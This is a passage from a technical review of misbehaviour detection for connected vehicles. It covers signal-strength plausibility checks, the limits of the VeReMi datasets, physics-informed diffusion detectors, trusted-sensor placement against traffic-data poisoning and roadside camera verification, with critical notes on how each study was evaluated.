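Signal strength did much better because it is separate evidence of distance. Radio signals weaken as they travel, so a car that claims to be 100 metres away should not have the signal of a car 300 metres away. For each metre of distance, So calculated the normal range of signal strength, then gave every vehicle a running score that fell with each abnormal message. This raised recall on the constant offset from less than 20% to 72%. *Physical Layer Plausibility Checks*, by So, Petit and Starobinski, reports the same overall scores and concludes that the method far outperforms learned detectors that use only message content. The exception was the random offset, on which both classifiers had slightly higher recall.

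The signals in So's study were simulated, and the attacker was assumed to transmit at constant power. An attacker could adjust the power to match the claimed distance from one receiver, but receivers at other distances would still detect a mismatch. To fool several receivers at once, the attacker would need an antenna that can aim a separate beam at each.

Giving a detector physical inputs does not protect its training data either. Sagduyu and colleagues successfully poisoned a detector that used up to 22 features, including measures of consistency over time and of plausibility compared with neighbouring vehicles.

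### How far VeReMi results carry over

Many of the detectors listed in *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems for 5G and Beyond* (2022) were tested on VeReMi or its extension. But van der Heijden and colleagues, who created VeReMi, warn against evaluating learned detectors on it alone. One reason for caution is the high share of attackers. In the version used by *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024), attackers make up 30% of vehicles in all 19 types of attack, which inflates precision.

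So et al. found another problem in the labels. Some attackers who were supposed to fake a stop never did it while another car was receiving their messages. The data still labelled them as attackers, so a classifier that judged their behaviour normal lost recall.

*VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these limits. Its dataset simulates city and motorway traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, with cautious, normal and aggressive drivers. Attackers make up 20% of vehicles, and the 15 attacks also falsify speed, heading, acceleration and time. Training and test data come from different parts of the city, so a detector cannot score well by memorising the roads. Hermann and colleagues found these attacks harder to detect than those in the VeReMi extension.

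The new labels mark a message as false only if it differs significantly from the truth. This fixes the problem So found, but very small falsifications now count as honest, so a detector that caught them would lose precision. The new dataset also leaves out signal strength, so nobody can repeat So's most successful check on it.

Another limit is that VeReMi NextGen applies its attacks to messages that have already been recorded, as *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) explains. No simulated car brakes because of a false message, so the data lack the knock-on effects of a real attack. *Context-Aware Misbehavior Detection Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2019) at least uses real driving, adding simulated noise and attacks to vehicle tracks from the NGSIM collection. These tracks were chosen because driving behaviour in them changes more abruptly than in common city and motorway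 scenarios.

### Motion equations inside a diffusion model

A learned detector can also use physics while it is learning what normal tracks look like. Sharma, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Physics-informed Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Trajectories*, did this with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. It works as follows:

1. In training, the researchers add a little noise to each track in up to 1,000 steps, until almost nothing of the track remains.
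2. The network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. It also receives the tracks of nearby vehicles.
3. To check a new track, the detector adds noise in the same way and then has the network remove it step by step.
4. The detector compares the rebuilt track with the original and raises an alarm if the difference reaches a threshold.

The motion equations enter in training. They come from the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel:

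dx/dt = v·cos ψ, dy/dt = v·sin ψ, dψ/dt = v·κ, dv/dt = a

Here x and y are the position, v is the speed, ψ is the heading, κ is the curvature of the path and a is the acceleration. For each equation, training squares the difference between the two sides, multiplies it by a chosen weight and adds the result to the network's penalty. If a rebuilt track has a speed of 20 metres per second along the x axis but its position advances by 30 metres each second, the difference is 10 metres per second and the penalty increases by 100 times the weight.

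The equations therefore influence which tracks the network can produce but do not test the incoming track directly. An impossible track should trigger an alarm because the network cannot rebuild it closely.

Sharma and colleagues used 17,621 road tracks from Beijing and two large collections of ship tracks, one of them from Danish waters. These data had no labelled attacks, so the researchers falsified some of the tracks. They shortened the time between positions, which changed the apparent speed by up to about 50%, and added sudden turns and gradual drifts.

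With 5% false tracks on the Beijing roads, removing the motion equations lowered F1 from 0.98 to 0.94, while removing only the information about nearby vehicles lowered it to 0.96. The best competing method reached 0.91. All versions learned from the same tracks, so the gain from the equations does not come from extra data.

The size of that gain is open to doubt because the scores vary less than results from separate experiments normally would. Each of the 11 methods compared has exactly the same accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on Danish ships as on Beijing roads. On the other ship collection, every score is exactly 0.01 lower. Every score also falls by exactly 0.02 when the share of false tracks rises from 5% to 10%, and by another 0.02 when it rises to 20%.

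The scores also do not fit a test in which 5% of tracks were false. In such a test, a precision of 97% and a recall of 99% would give an accuracy of 99.8%, but the paper reports 98%. The scores fit a test in which about half the tracks were false. If so, the false alarm rate was about 3% with the equations and 7% without. At those rates, if only 5% of tracks were false, precision would be about 63% with the equations and 41% without, which is still a useful improvement but far below 97%.

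Motion equations help detect tracks that no vehicle could follow, such as an old track replayed at the wrong speed, but not false tracks that a vehicle could have followed. For example, adding a constant offset to every position leaves dx/dt and dy/dt unchanged, so the shifted track satisfies all the equations. The network might still detect that the shifted track does not fit the surrounding traffic.

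The Beijing data also contained no recorded speeds, so Sharma and colleagues calculated them from the positions. A falsified position therefore automatically produced a matching speed. A separate speed sensor would provide an independent measurement to check against the positions using the equations. The paper mentions Simon Weckert's 99 phones as an example of the threat, although their tracks were real.

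### Where to put a few trusted sensors

Trusted sensors can expose a false report even when it obeys the laws of motion, but a city cannot put them everywhere. Yu, Thorpe and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind *BehaviorGuard*, asked in *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* where a limited number of sensors would help most.

In their model, an attacker falsifies the live traffic volumes that a planner uses to route vehicles. The planner has a list of possible attack types and knows the average size and spread of the error that each would add to every road. The method then has four steps:

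1. Calculate the best routes for each type of attack.
2. Group attacks that call for similar routes. The planner does not need to tell these apart.
3. For each area, calculate how well sensors there would distinguish attacks from different groups.
4. Choose the areas that best separate the most similar pair of attacks, within the budget. If several choices are equally good, pick the one that separates all pairs best on average.

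For a single road, the measure in step 3 is essentially the squared difference between the average errors under two attacks, divided by the sum of the errors' variances. Suppose one attack adds 300 vehicles an hour to the reports from a road in the north and another does the same in the south. Under both attacks, the errors have a standard deviation of 50 on every road. A sensor on the northern road would score 300²/(50² + 50²) = 18 for this pair. A sensor in the east would score zero, because both attacks would look the same there.

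Once the sensors are in place, the planner corrects the reports on the roads they cover. For other roads, the planner estimates the error by giving more weight to the attack types that best fit the sensor readings.

Yu and colleagues tested this on a standard model of Anaheim, California, with 416 junctions and 914 road links. They divided it into 27 areas by postcode and defined one attack type for each. Vehicles travelled between only two pairs of places, along eight possible routes, so attacks in 20 of the areas made little difference to the best routing. The 27 attacks fell into only five groups. Sensors in five well-chosen areas brought the total travel cost close to its minimum. With sensors in randomly chosen areas, the cost could be much higher, depending on the attack.

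The comparison with random placement separates the effect of the placement method from the effect of having extra trusted readings. Trusted readings make the correction possible, and good placement makes a small number of them more effective.

However, the simulated attacks were very crude. On average, they added false traffic equal to 30 times a road's capacity, while the true volume was half the capacity. Simply checking whether a road could carry the reported traffic would have exposed all of them without a sensor.

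The test also gives the planner unrealistic knowledge. The list of possible attacks leaves out "no attack", so the test does not measure false alarms, and the sensors reveal the exact error on the roads they cover. If an attacker used an unlisted attack in an area without sensors, the planner would detect no error on the monitored roads and could correct for an attack that was not happening. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume errors on different roads are independent and that they do not know how well the calculation scales to larger networks.

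### Cameras at traffic lights

In *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm*, Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues (2026) also tested placement, using cameras at traffic lights as a trusted source to check individual vehicles. They aimed to detect an attack called SixPack, in which the attacker falsely reports emergency braking while driving on, then gradually brings the reported position back to the true one, keeping every reported movement plausible.

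When a car reports a position within 100 metres of the lights, the detector checks the camera data for a vehicle within 2 metres of that position. If there is none, it raises an alarm.

The researchers simulated part of Luxembourg with 43 sets of traffic lights and 536 vehicles, 27 of them attackers. They compared the cameras with the plausibility check that worked best against this attack in F2MD, a widely used detection framework. They installed cameras at the largest junctions first and ran each setting 100 times.

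The cameras raised no false alarms in any setting. F2MD's precision was just above 0.4 when 10% of vehicles took part and fell to about 0.23 when all did. The cameras' F1 rose as more junctions had cameras and reached 0.94 when all 43 did, which implies a recall of about 89%. Reducing the cameras' range from 100 to 50 metres reduced performance only slightly.

This gain comes from extra information, because F2MD had only the vehicles' own messages. The camera rule is simple and involves no learned boundary between honest and false messages. It checks only whether some vehicle is near the reported position, so an attacker could claim the position of a real car, especially one that sends no messages of its own.

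### When the trusted source fails

Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues treat roadside equipment as fully trusted because public authorities control it. *IPEK* (2026), a system that rates how far vehicles can be trusted, also assumes that roadside units are trustworthy and always accessible. But *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) lists malware that can make a roadside unit behave abnormally.

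If an attacker controls the camera data, the detector can accept false positions and flag cars that report true ones. A third source, such as radio signal strength, could show whether the car or the camera is wrong, if at most one of the three is false. The third source has to be independent, because two cameras that run the same software on the same network, for example, may fail together.

Wang's experiments with roadside units and loop detectors showed how quickly errors in the reference data reduce its value. The camera check, which allows a 2-metre difference between a car's GPS position and the camera's measurement, has the same weakness. If that difference has a standard deviation of half a metre along each axis for honest cars, only about 0.03% of honest messages fall outside the tolerance, but 14% do if the standard deviation is 1 metre. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues note that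 GPS can be off by 1 to 5 metres among tall buildings, so the perfect precision in their simulation is unlikely to hold in a city centre. A tolerance of 5 metres would prevent many of these false alarms, but an attacker could then shift a car's reported position by a whole lane.

**Trusted data can be absent.** The camera detector discards messages from outside its range, so an attacker can still falsify positions between junctions. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues also point out that the equipment is expensive to install and maintain, which may be hard to justify on quiet rural roads. Where cameras don't cover the road, a vehicle has to rely on motion checks and learned detectors, which still have their original weaknesses.

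A lack of trusted data also affects detectors that need it only for setup. So's signal-strength check requires the normal range of signal strengths in each area, which varies with buildings and trees. The paper suggests that roadside units could provide this range. If a unit is compromised, vehicles cannot rely on the check alone. As a fallback, the paper proposes that each vehicle learn the range itself or with its neighbours. An attacker who sends false positions while vehicles are learning the range would poison the detector's training data.
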